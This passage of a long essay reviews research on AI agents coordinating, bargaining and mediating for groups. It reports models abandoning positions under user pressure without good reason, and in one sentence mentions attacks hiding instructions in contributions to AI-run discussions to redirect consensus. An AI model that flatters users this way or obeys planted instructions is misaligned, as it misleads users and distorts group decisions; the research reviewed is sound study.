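Apart from conflicts of interest, whether tuned agents help or harm a group depends on the kind of coordination the group needs. In some tasks, everyone has to make the same choice. Two friends who lose each other in a city and can't call each other must pick the same meeting place, but it doesn't matter which. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often do this by choosing a *focal point*, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to its value, such as the main railway station.

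Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether AI models can do the same. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured success by the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If *n* players choose among several options and *m*ⱼ of them pick option *j*, that chance is

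CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If seven of ten players pick one option and three pick another, it is (42 + 6)/90, or 0.53.

When simply asked to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to choose whatever was in the middle, while people also used cultural cues. Models matched or beat people when told to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans. Longer reasoning did not help, and sometimes ended in an arbitrary choice such as the first option on the list. The main results come from older open-weight models.

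Models from the same family matched better than a mixture, because their answers varied less. Personal tuning could therefore make this kind of coordination harder. Aharon and colleagues point out that players who find different things salient may have no focal point in common. If the birdwatcher's assistant picks the marsh and the parent's assistant picks the school, two good assistants will send their users to different places. The structure of a problem can sometimes still lead them to the same answer, as when a town has only one bridge. The experiment did not include assistants tuned to individual users, so how much tuning would reduce matching is unknown.

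### Dividing up

Other tasks require people to make different choices. The fifty volunteers with sandbags must split between the north and south banks, and it would be a disaster if they all reasoned their way to the same bank.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied a task of this kind. Nine agents each have one job to finish and one chance to send it to a server. Server A can take six jobs and server B two, so the group can finish at most eight. Server A has just recovered from a failure, and all nine agents see a record that it is working again. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate. If *a* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the group finishes

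min(*a*, 6) + min(*b*, 2) jobs.

Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their jobs to A, leaving B idle, and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favored the smaller server and finished 4.88.

This failure is the reverse of Olson's, because selfishness would have helped the group. An agent that expects the other eight to choose A has a two-in-three chance of success if it also chooses A and is certain to succeed if it chooses B, so a purely selfish agent would choose B. The agents all made the same choice because they had received exactly the same text and responded to it in the same way. If nine agents each chose A independently with a probability of 0.74, they would finish 7.40 jobs on average, which is the best that identical agents choosing independently can do.

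Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to what each agent saw, without saying what it was for. In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. Both versions used the same numbers overall and differed only in how the researchers distributed them among the groups.

| Model | Jobs finished with no number | With the same number for all nine | With different numbers |
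|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose A almost equally often in both versions, 160 times out of 216 with common numbers and 158 times with different ones. But with a common number, agents in the same group tended to make the same choice, and seven of the 24 groups sent most of their jobs to the small server. With different numbers, the agents in each group split between the two options. The effect depends on the model, since the numbers did not affect Haiku's choices and the small gain for Luna was not statistically significant.

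Telling the agents more about the competition did not reliably help. When Haiku agents were told that nine agents were waiting, they all stayed at A. The same information improved or worsened the results for Luna, depending on the layout of the report. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), an earlier experiment by the same team, gave agents a stronger hint by warning them that other drivers might follow the same advice about a clear road. The agents all drew the same conclusion and avoided the road, so the congestion remained.

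Agents can divide things up without talking if they can see who should take what. Aharon and colleagues had a model play a game with records of human players, in which each side assigns every disk on a board to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both get a penalty. The larger of two OpenAI open-weight models did about as well as a strategy that gives every disk to the nearer player. Both sides could use distance to decide whose disk it was, but nothing in the server task distinguished one agent from another.

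Tuning might provide the missing differences, since nine assistants tuned to different people are less likely to respond identically to the same news. But differences help only if they spread people in the right proportions, which random numbers tend to do and personal preferences may not. If 45 of the 50 volunteers live near the north bank and dislike long walks, well-tuned advice will leave only five people on the south bank.

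Johnson (2026) reports in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that more variety can even make crowding worse. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them. A mix of different models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than simple identical agents did when it could serve fewer than about half of them, but the mix did better when it could serve more than half. This is weak evidence about assistants, because the models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and received only a string of digits showing recent demand. The simple agents also had an unfair advantage, because Johnson set each one to try the resource with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents, and the other agents never received that information.

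Combining a common rule with individual differences works better than using either alone. In another of Ezaki and colleagues' tests, each agent had a private number and was told to choose B if the number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. GPT-6.1 Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight only because the number of agents who drew below 0.22 varied. An incomplete rule, which left agents with higher numbers free to choose, helped Haiku but made Luna worse because too many of its free agents also chose B. The volunteers could do better still if those from odd-numbered houses went to the north bank and those from even-numbered houses went to the south, as long as the town has about as many of each and everyone's assistant passes on the same rule.

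## Can personal agents bargain and form coalitions for their users?

The strongest objection to the thesis is that personal agents could pay one another and sign contracts. In the experiment with the overnight computing budget, Omar's agent had nothing to gain by giving up his jobs. If Nadia's agent could have paid it to do so, both users might have been better off. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical trade between two assistants trying to make the same holiday booking. The assistant whose user cares less about the booking gives it up in exchange for virtual currency, which it can spend later on something that matters more to its user.

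### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many conflicts privately if their rights are clear and bargaining takes little time or money. Suppose a baker's night ovens keep a neighbour awake. Baking at night is worth 300 euros a week to the baker, and undisturbed sleep is worth 200 to the neighbour.

If the baker has the right to make noise, the neighbour will offer at most 200 euros for quiet, the baker will refuse, and the ovens will run. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the baker can buy permission for, say, 250 euros, which leaves both 50 euros better off than under a ban. The ovens run in either case, and the right only determines whether the baker has to pay. But if arranging and policing the deal costs 150 euros a week, more than the joint gain of 100, there is no deal, and the ovens stop even though they are worth more than the sleep.

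In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make such transaction costs very low. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and start them early, for example by bargaining over a summer rental 18 months ahead. People might also attempt deals that previously weren't worth the trouble.

Agents could also make it practical to use better methods of matching people. In *deferred acceptance*, applicants approach their first choice, each recipient provisionally keeps the best offer so far, and rejected applicants move down their lists until every applicant is matched or has run out of options. Afterwards, no applicant and recipient would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The flood town could use this method to match volunteers with households that need help, but everyone would have to rank dozens of options. Shahidi and colleagues think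 agents could produce such rankings from a description in ordinary words, though they call the overall effect on welfare an empirical question. One of the five, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a commercial interest in how shopping agents develop.

### Krier's three cases

Krier makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagining agents that bargain over how people's daily activities affect others, as well as over purchases. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

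In the first case, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma, and the family's agent asks a higher price for diesel fumes than the neighbours' agents do. Suppose the short cut saves the truck 3 euros. Thirty-nine households would accept 5 cents each and the family wants 1.50 euros, so the street would charge 3.45 euros in total, and the truck takes another route. On the next street, all forty households would accept 5 cents, so the truck's agent pays 2 euros and the truck drives through. A ban would have closed both streets to the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero or below.

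In the second case, a developer wants to put up an ugly building. Today the developer and the homeowners would compete to influence the planning authority. In Krier's version, the homeowners pool their agents in a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the residents value the street as it is more than the developer values the site, the developer doesn't build.

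In Krier's third case, a factory proposes to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Few of them have any bargaining power alone, and organising them would normally take too long. Their agents form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the pollution, which Krier claims solves the collective action problem "instantly".

These residents don't have to read the same news or meet each other. If the system worked, losing common knowledge would matter much less, because the agents could find out who wants what and commit their users to act on it. Krier thinks it could even help people who are now too scattered to notice a common interest, such as future tenants who would pay lower rents if the developer built.

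### Who is funding and building it

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has put nearly £50 million into its *Scaling Trust* programme, which aims to let agents negotiate securely for people. Obadia (2026) sets out the programme's vision of agents as "faithful representatives" that keep adjusting to what their users want. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million for open-source tools and basic research. ARIA is also building an Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, where teams' agents will run small businesses, make payments and operate machines, with several million pounds in prizes. ARIA planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027.

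The second version of ARIA's *Scaling Trust Programme Thesis* added research on security and dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar, according to its change log. That choice matters if the main obstacle turns out to be people's incentives rather than the security of their agents.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* offers designs for others to build. Forethought, a research organisation, describes automated negotiation in roughly these steps:

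1. Each person's delegate reads background documents and asks about anything important that it is unsure of.
2. The delegates talk to a neutral mediator, which can hear private information without passing it on.
3. The mediator looks for deals that everyone would think well of.
4. Each delegate brings a proposal back to its user and explains why getting more would be difficult.

Forethought suggests starting with agents that negotiate something like the temperature of an office. It considers high-stakes use out of reach for now, because the necessary security doesn't exist and nobody knows how to make an agent serve a person's deeper interests instead of pleasing them in the short term. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether self-interested agents can cooperate through contracts they write themselves, a possibility it describes as largely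 unexplored.

### What happens when people use AI negotiators

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of different colours. A chip could be worth more to one player than to another, and players knew only their own values. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns.

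Every group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could refuse the help on any turn. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a share of the most it could have gained. In an earlier study, groups without AI averaged 53.7% on this measure.

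| Form of help | Change in the group's gains (percentage points) | Players who would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |
| None | no change (baseline) | 21% |

People preferred the help that left them in control, but only the Delegate seemed to make groups noticeably richer. The evidence for this gain is suggestive at best, because the effect is not statistically significant after correcting for testing three forms of help, and comparing new players with those in an earlier study adds uncertainty.

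The first version of the paper, in February 2026, reported that even people who did not use the Delegate benefited from others' access to it. The revised version is more cautious. In games with a Delegate, players who never let it propose a trade gained 21.8% of the group's maximum on average, while those who did gained 20.1%. Players in groups without AI gained 17.9%. So players who delegated didn't clearly do better than those in the same games who didn't. The difference between these non-users and players in groups without AI was not statistically significant, and the non-users may have been better bargainers, since players chose whether to delegate. Players also couldn't tell when a proposal came from an AI model, and they might have been warier if they could.

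The Advisor may have helped less because people made its suggestions more cautious. They changed 29% of its proposals, and about half of the changes made the trade smaller. Zhu and colleagues point out that small, even swaps can show that a person is trustworthy, which matters little in a nine-turn game between strangers but a good deal between neighbours. Slow model responses also put the Advisor and the Coach at a disadvantage, using up over ten seconds of each sixty-second turn.

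Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to ordinary life because the agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each an agent and a $100 budget. The agents haggled on the office's messaging system without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants rated the deals as fair on the whole, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

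Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market, two of which assigned some people a weaker model. For the same item, an agent using the stronger model, Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than one using Haiku 4.5. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

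Users' instructions made less difference than the choice of model. Some employees asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness, but after Anthropic accounted for their asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on what they paid or received. Users could evidently change how their agents spoke more easily than they could get better deals. One agent, for example, followed its instructions to haggle as a down-on-his-luck cowboy.

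The participants were volunteers at an AI company, and the models are now old. More importantly, every deal in both experiments was between two parties. Neither tested coalitions or payment for a shared good such as the flood barrier.

### Starting rights and unequal wealth

Before a truck operator can pay residents for polluting their street, somebody has to decide that the residents have a right to clean air. Krier accepts that agents can't make this decision, and argues that the starting rights should come from existing law, with democratic politics changing them where necessary. Agents might improve that politics by passing on citizens' views continuously instead of once every few years. But this reply doesn't answer a large part of the thesis, since the town would still need to put an issue on its agenda and decide on it together before the agents had anything to trade.

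The choice of rights also affects more than who gets paid, because people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to acquire it (the *endowment effect*). Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct this tendency in its user or represent it faithfully.

Some people will have better agents than others, as in Project Deal. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that this advantage could add up quickly if agents negotiate thousands of times more often than people do. Krier replies that agents will become so cheap that differences in quality will shrink, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. In the meantime, governments could provide everyone with a basic agent, much as they provide public defenders, or hand out vouchers for computing power. Shahidi and colleagues also expect copying to keep prices low, unless adding computing power keeps improving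 results.

Who owns the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring to a platform from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends to visitors and may use to steer them. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, warns that platforms could keep most of the gains by shutting out people's own agents.

Even if everyone had equally good agents, poor people would still accept lower prices. If a poor street's residents need the money and a rich street's don't, their agents will send the trucks down the poor street. Krier recognises this problem, giving the example of a farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory because he needs cash. As a remedy, Krier proposes that agents use markets for matters such as delivery routes and equal votes for matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. This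 could work, but people would have to agree which matters to decide by vote, and the richer street would prefer a market for trucks.

### Holdouts and free riders

A homeowner could block the bargaining club's deal by demanding an absurd price. Krier argues that members do best to be honest, because exaggerating can prevent the deal but cannot increase their own payment. However, exaggerating can increase it if the club sets one price for all members. Suppose three owners would accept 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 euros, and the developer would pay each of them up to 60,000. All three must agree, so the common price has to be at least 40,000. If any owner claims to need 55,000, the price rises to 55,000 for all three, and the deal still goes through.

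The club could instead let the developer set the price in a sealed bid. The owners would then gain nothing by exaggerating, but the developer would gain by bidding low, and a bid of 35,000 would prevent a deal that could have made everyone better off. As Forethought acknowledges, mathematical results show that people will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator unless the system gives up many good deals. It hopes for designs in which people rarely gain by lying or can't easily tell when they would.

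Krier adds two stronger measures. Owners who claim a very high value would pay a regular fee in proportion to it. At 1% a year, for example, a $10 million claim would cost $100,000 annually. Groups that block a project would have to compensate the people who lose out because it was blocked. These measures would discourage bluffing, though the fee would also affect someone who sincerely would not leave a family home at any price. Holdouts are unlikely to accept either measure voluntarily, so the law would have to impose them.

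The 10,000 residents face the opposite problem if the factory already has the right to pollute. Suppose the extra emissions earn the factory 5 million euros and do 600 euros of harm to each resident, 6 million in all. If the factory needs the residents' consent, their coalition can stop the plan by asking for more than 5 million. If it doesn't need their consent, the residents must raise 5 million to pay the factory not to pollute more. At 500 euros each, everyone would gain 100 euros, but a resident who leaves the payment to the others would gain 600.

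Agents could write a contract that binds only if all 10,000 residents sign. Nobody could then free-ride, but a single refusal would block the plan, and some residents will have told their assistants never to sign anything. If 9,000 signatures are enough, each signer pays about 556 euros, which is still worthwhile. But anyone who expects 9,000 others to sign does better by staying out, however fast the agents negotiate.

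*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that replace workers with AI and harm one another through the market for their products. Bargaining can't sustain the coalition these firms need, because each firm gains by leaving it, even when negotiation costs nothing. Coase himself accepted that private bargaining fails when very many parties are involved.

Krier's third case is therefore convincing when residents have the right to refuse, but much weaker when they have to pay. They would have to pay for the flood barrier, because the threat comes from a river and there is no other party with whom to negotiate permission or compensation. Agents could still help the town work out a fair levy and find out whether most households would support it, but the council would still have to collect it.

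The factory and its competitors could also form coalitions easily. Forethought warns that the same tools could help companies fix prices and help small groups plot coups, especially if the negotiations are secret.

### Rulers and things without a price

Contracts need someone to enforce them, and nobody can reliably enforce one against the state. A government might promise farmers yearly payments for letting their fields flood, then change the law once the money runs short. In Krier's account, the economist Daron Acemoglu calls this the political Coase theorem problem, in which rulers can't credibly promise not to use their power later, so some mutually beneficial deals never happen.

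Krier replies that public records of agents' deals would make it more embarrassing for rulers to break those deals, and that automated audits could expose corruption. That would help where voters can punish a government, but only if they notice the broken promise and expect others to act on it too, which brings back the problem of common knowledge. If assistants mention an audit only to users who care about farming, a minister may have little reason to worry about it.

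Some things should not be for sale. Krier's example is a discovery that would let one person start a pandemic. Agents can't bargain with someone who wants to start one, so the state has to forbid it and use force if necessary. For less extreme cases, such as the look of a neighbourhood, Krier proposes the system of equal votes. The marsh behind the flood barrier is a harder case. An assistant could work out what payment the birdwatcher would accept for losing it, but the birdwatcher may feel that nobody living now is entitled to sell it, and people born later will have no agents in the negotiation.

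### Requests that cost nothing to send

People make too many requests when making them takes no effort. Shahidi and colleagues describe how AI lets job seekers send hundreds of tailored applications, which gives employers more to read and makes good candidates harder to find. A town council could have the same problem if a thousand assistants each objected to every planning notice.

Krier comes closest to answering this with the example of an airline that serves nuts to everyone. The airline can't tell a life-threatening allergy from a mild dislike, so it refuses all special requests in case it gets thousands. Krier expects agents to show how strongly each passenger feels and to arrange compensation, which would let the airline accommodate the serious cases. But a passenger's agent has a reason to exaggerate unless someone checks its claims or false claims cost money. If passengers have to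 pay to back up their claims, a poor passenger with a dangerous allergy may lose to a rich one who likes nuts.

Shahidi and colleagues suggest charging for messages. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI systems for reading their pages. Receivers also need to know they are dealing with separate people, because one person could set up hundreds of agents. The factory would want proof that the 10,000 residents exist before negotiating with them. Digital identity cards or iris scans could confirm that each resident is a unique person, though both would need wide adoption.

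A reader's comment below Krier's essay raises a related objection that the essay doesn't directly answer. Some frictions are useful because the effort of overcoming them shows how much a person cares. A council that received forty handwritten letters about wet cellars could once infer that the residents cared enough to write them, but it can't infer that from four hundred automatic ones. A fee would again deter people who care little, but willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as concern. Giving every resident the same limited number of points to spend across all local issues might work better, because they would have to choose among issues, as the agents in the holiday example do when they give way on one request to save their currency for another. Krier's proposed equal allowance of computing credits could serve the same purpose if people couldn't buy more.

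### Is a deal between agents collective control?

Suppose the agents of all 10,000 residents reach a good settlement with the factory. Most residents never discussed the pollution, and many don't know there was a deal. It is unclear whether the residents have controlled anything together.

One view is that residents gain control when their agents bargain with a factory, because the factory's behaviour then depends on what they want. People already act through intermediaries whose work they seldom follow. Few union members read every clause of a pay agreement, and Krier notes that citizens don't vote on each financial regulation. Without an agent, scattered residents would often have no influence at all, so one that gets them clean air or fair compensation gives them more control than a right to hold meetings that nobody attends.

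There is some evidence that software can represent people's political views better than a crude choice between parties. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than a rule that assumed people always prefer the proposals of the candidate who shares their left-wing or right-wing politics. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of voters also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

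The opposite answer is that satisfying people's preferences is not the same as letting them decide, because discussion can change what they want. The shopkeeper who opposes the levy might support it after hearing the parent describe last year's flood. An agent that knows only the shopkeeper's recorded views would bargain for a lower levy. Predicting which of two policies someone would choose also doesn't show who selected those policies.

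People can't object to a deal they don't know about. Krier wants noise limits and parking rules to adjust automatically as preferences change, but residents who don't know the current rule can hardly campaign against it. Even people who know about a deal may not notice that it is a bad one. Project Deal's participants saw their own purchases and prices but did not notice when a weaker model cost them money. Residents would find it much harder to notice that their agents had accepted too little compensation for air pollution. Attackers could also interfere with the negotiation. Gudiño-Rosero studies attacks in which someone hides instructions in a contribution to an AI-run discussion to suppress opinions or redirect the consensus.

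Residents can't hold their personal agents to account as easily as voters can hold elected representatives to account. Voters in a town all know they have the same mayor, and together they can replace the mayor with someone who will reverse a decision. A resident unhappy with the factory deal can switch agents, but the deal stays in place. To undo it, the residents would first have to learn that they were all part of it.

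How much this matters depends on the deal. People can reasonably leave thousands of small bargains, such as 5 cents for a passing truck, to software without public debate, as long as they can look them up. Ten years of extra pollution matters more because it is hard to reverse and affects everyone at once. Rothschild distinguishes an agent that assists from one that completes the transaction. Forethought's delegates return with a proposal, so each resident would have to agree to the settlement, while the agents in Project Deal closed deals without asking their users. But even 10,000 separate approvals would show only that each resident accepted the offer individually. If the factory later broke its promise, the residents would still need to find one another before they could do anything about it.

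## Which designs keep personal control while restoring common ground?

Users can control most of what an assistant does while some of what it tells them stays the same for everyone. In the flood town, every assistant could give the river forecast, the cost of the barrier and the date of the vote in identical words, then explain them however its user prefers. The shopkeeper would still get a calculation of the levy and the parent a flood map, but both would start from the same information.

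### The same facts, and a count of who has them

Organisers of public discussions already give participants a shared set of facts. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) cite deliberative polls, where everyone receives the same balanced briefing, and suggest that an AI model could answer participants' questions from pre-vetted documents. The British study *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* suggests that chatbots can convey facts well. But it measured what individuals learned, and a household that has learned the forecast still can't tell whether its neighbours know it too.

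Assistants would therefore also need to report how many households have received the core. Such a count could expose people who would rather not say what they read. Krier mentions differential privacy as a way for agents to share information safely. It is a family of methods that add random noise to individual data. In a simple version, each assistant secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant reports truthfully whether its household got the forecast. If it lands tails, the assistant tosses again and answers yes or no at random. If 900 of 1,000 households got the forecast, about 450 will truthfully say yes and another 250 will say yes by chance. The council subtracts 250 from the 700 and doubles the result to get 900, usually with an error of less than 55. Nobody can be sure whether any particular household's answer was true, though repeating the exercise daily would gradually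 weaken that protection.

The core reduces users' control somewhat, because the tenant who asked for no local politics would have to see at least a line or two. The town could let people opt out and exclude them from the count. The count would then stay accurate, but it would no longer reassure anyone if many people opted out.

Residents also need to know where they disagree. Forethought sketches a system that privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps the main considerations and points of dispute, and sends participants a summary to correct. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible, but isn't sure that current models can accurately map a debate in progress. People would have to trust the system with their private answers, and some might lie to it to get their way.

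### The Habermas Machine

Knowing where the neighbours disagree is only a start if the town has to agree on something. The best-known attempt to help with that is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built on a language model that is now long out of date. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. It works as follows:

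1. About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if in an election.
3. The participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine revises the statement in light of the criticisms. The participants rank the new versions, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

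The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, randomly picking one member of each to write statements for the others. These mediators got some training and a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer but no better at including the minority's view.

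The criticism stage seems to have helped. Participants preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time. A further experiment showed that they weren't just rewarding their own extra effort, because revisions based on their criticisms still ranked higher than new statements written without those criticisms.

Groups were also less divided after mediation, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 and an even split scores 0. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* notes that the results held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population.

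The flood town has a thousand households, far more than any group in these experiments. In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues imagine almost exactly this case. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be much easier than checking a single summary of a thousand opinions. Nobody has shown that this works. Tessler and colleagues also warn that statements written to please large groups may be short and bland.

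Participants keep control over what they write and don't have to reveal it to one another. But they never meet, so they may not build the trust they need to carry out a decision. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment that kept people in direct contact. American voters who disagreed about gun control talked to each other while a model suggested less hostile wording, which they accepted about two thirds of the time. When they accepted it, they rated the conversations better and showed more respect for each other's right to disagree.

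Some people may not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

### Sending an agent to deliberate

Reading, writing and ranking take time, so a later project let people send an agent instead. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where each user's agent interviews the user, keeps notes, and joins discussions while the user is away. The agent writes an opinion, can propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents propose.

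The agents' opinions resembled each other more than their users' views probably did. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but 36 of the 54 opinions in one discussion also began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive.

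Users could correct anything their agent had written, and the site emailed them weekly to suggest something to check, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. The right to correct an agent evidently gives people little control if they rarely look at what it does.

Low and colleagues also found a tension between statements that represent everyone and statements that a policymaker could act on. Two AI judges rated how readily someone could act on each statement. They gave the site's winning statements 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, and gave statements from a model told to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. One judge found the specific statements far less representative than the site's own, but the other found them nearly as representative.

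### Does approval show that people deliberated?

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) objects that people can approve a statement without having thought through one another's reasons. Approval ratings therefore can't show whether the Habermas Machine helped its users reason together or found wording that nobody minded.

Flechtner proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. For each pair of people, *c* is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and *p* is the correlation between their rankings of the options. The group's score is

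DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs).

Suppose the shopkeeper opposes the barrier because of the levy, and the birdwatcher opposes it because of the marsh. Their rankings are similar (*p* = 0.8) but their reasons are not (*c* = 0.2), so the pair scores −0.2. After a long talk, *c* rises to 0.5 and *p* falls to 0.6, so their score rises to 0.8. They now agree less about what to do, but their agreements and disagreements follow from reasons they both recognise.

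Flechtner applied the index to 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, on 12 topics that human assemblies had also discussed. In 1,320 runs the agents held a discussion, and in the other 660 they only answered the survey twice, as a baseline. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as people's. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents improved their index by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 for the human assemblies. Their initial views were also only about a third as varied as people's. Giving the agents personas based on real participants produced more than enough variety, but the index still didn't improve.

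These results count against systems like Habermolt, in which agents deliberate in people's place. They are weaker evidence about the Habermas Machine, whose participants were human, and Flechtner calls its success underdetermined rather than wrong. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the Habermas Machine's users the index survey before and after a session.

### Assistants that bring up disagreement

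Even a good public discussion won't help much if residents go home to assistants that tell them they were right. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) propose that assistants do three things when a question involves contested values. *Scoping* means saying that a view is one of several reasonable ones. *Signalling* means pointing out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence. *Repair* means changing position only when given a reason, not just because the user insists.

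They tested two older models with short scripted conversations. In each, a user expressed a value judgement while asking for advice, then pressed the point harder without a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of 100. Human coders judged that only 18.4% of Sonnet's changes of position and 11.2% of GPT-4o's were justified by a good reason. The models changed position least often on questions with checkable facts and most often on personal and professional matters.

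The researchers also combine the three behaviours into one score, but Sonnet's reported average of 0.21 is hard to reconcile with the score's definition. A reply scores zero unless it includes scoping, and only 11.6% of Sonnet's final replies did, so the average should be at most 0.116 unless the researchers excluded many conversations. The simpler counts are safer to rely on. They show that the problem existed in these two models under deliberate pressure, but the researchers did not build or test an assistant that solves it.

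Such an assistant could still follow its user's values. It might tell the shopkeeper, "By your own standards the levy is hard to justify, but many of your neighbours care more about the school road." This adds some friction, which Naveed and Fain's participants disliked. If users can switch the behaviour off, those who most need it may be the first to do so.

### Serving a group as well as a person

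Disagreements also need to be settled, and an assistant loyal to one user has no authority to settle them. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, one coordinator usually served a group better than separate agents did. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) describes how an assistant for several parties might work. The assistant would represent roles, such as a householder, a tenant or the council's engineer, each with its own duties and sources of evidence. It would record why it included each role, show users whose views contributed to an answer, and follow a stated rule for closing a dispute, such as a compromise, an arbiter's ruling or referral to a human.

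Ratto and colleagues recognise that choosing the roles is a political decision. If the roles leave out people downstream, whom the barrier might flood, the assistant can balance every other interest perfectly and still produce an unfair plan. The proposal is conceptual, and they do not test it. It would also require residents to share information with an assistant that also serves other people's interests.

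Krier proposes combining an assistant's loyalties in nested layers. The outermost layer is the law, which no user can override. Inside it are the rules of the company that provides the assistant. Within these limits, the assistant acts as its user's advocate, and the user has complete privacy and control over the profile it builds.

This arrangement specifies what an assistant must refuse to do for its user, but few of its duties to the neighbours. Krier allows for more layers, so a town could add one. Its residents might vote to require every assistant used there to deliver flood notices unchanged and tell the council whether they arrived. The town could respect Krier's privacy condition by letting the council receive that answer but never the user's profile.

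### Values that preferences miss

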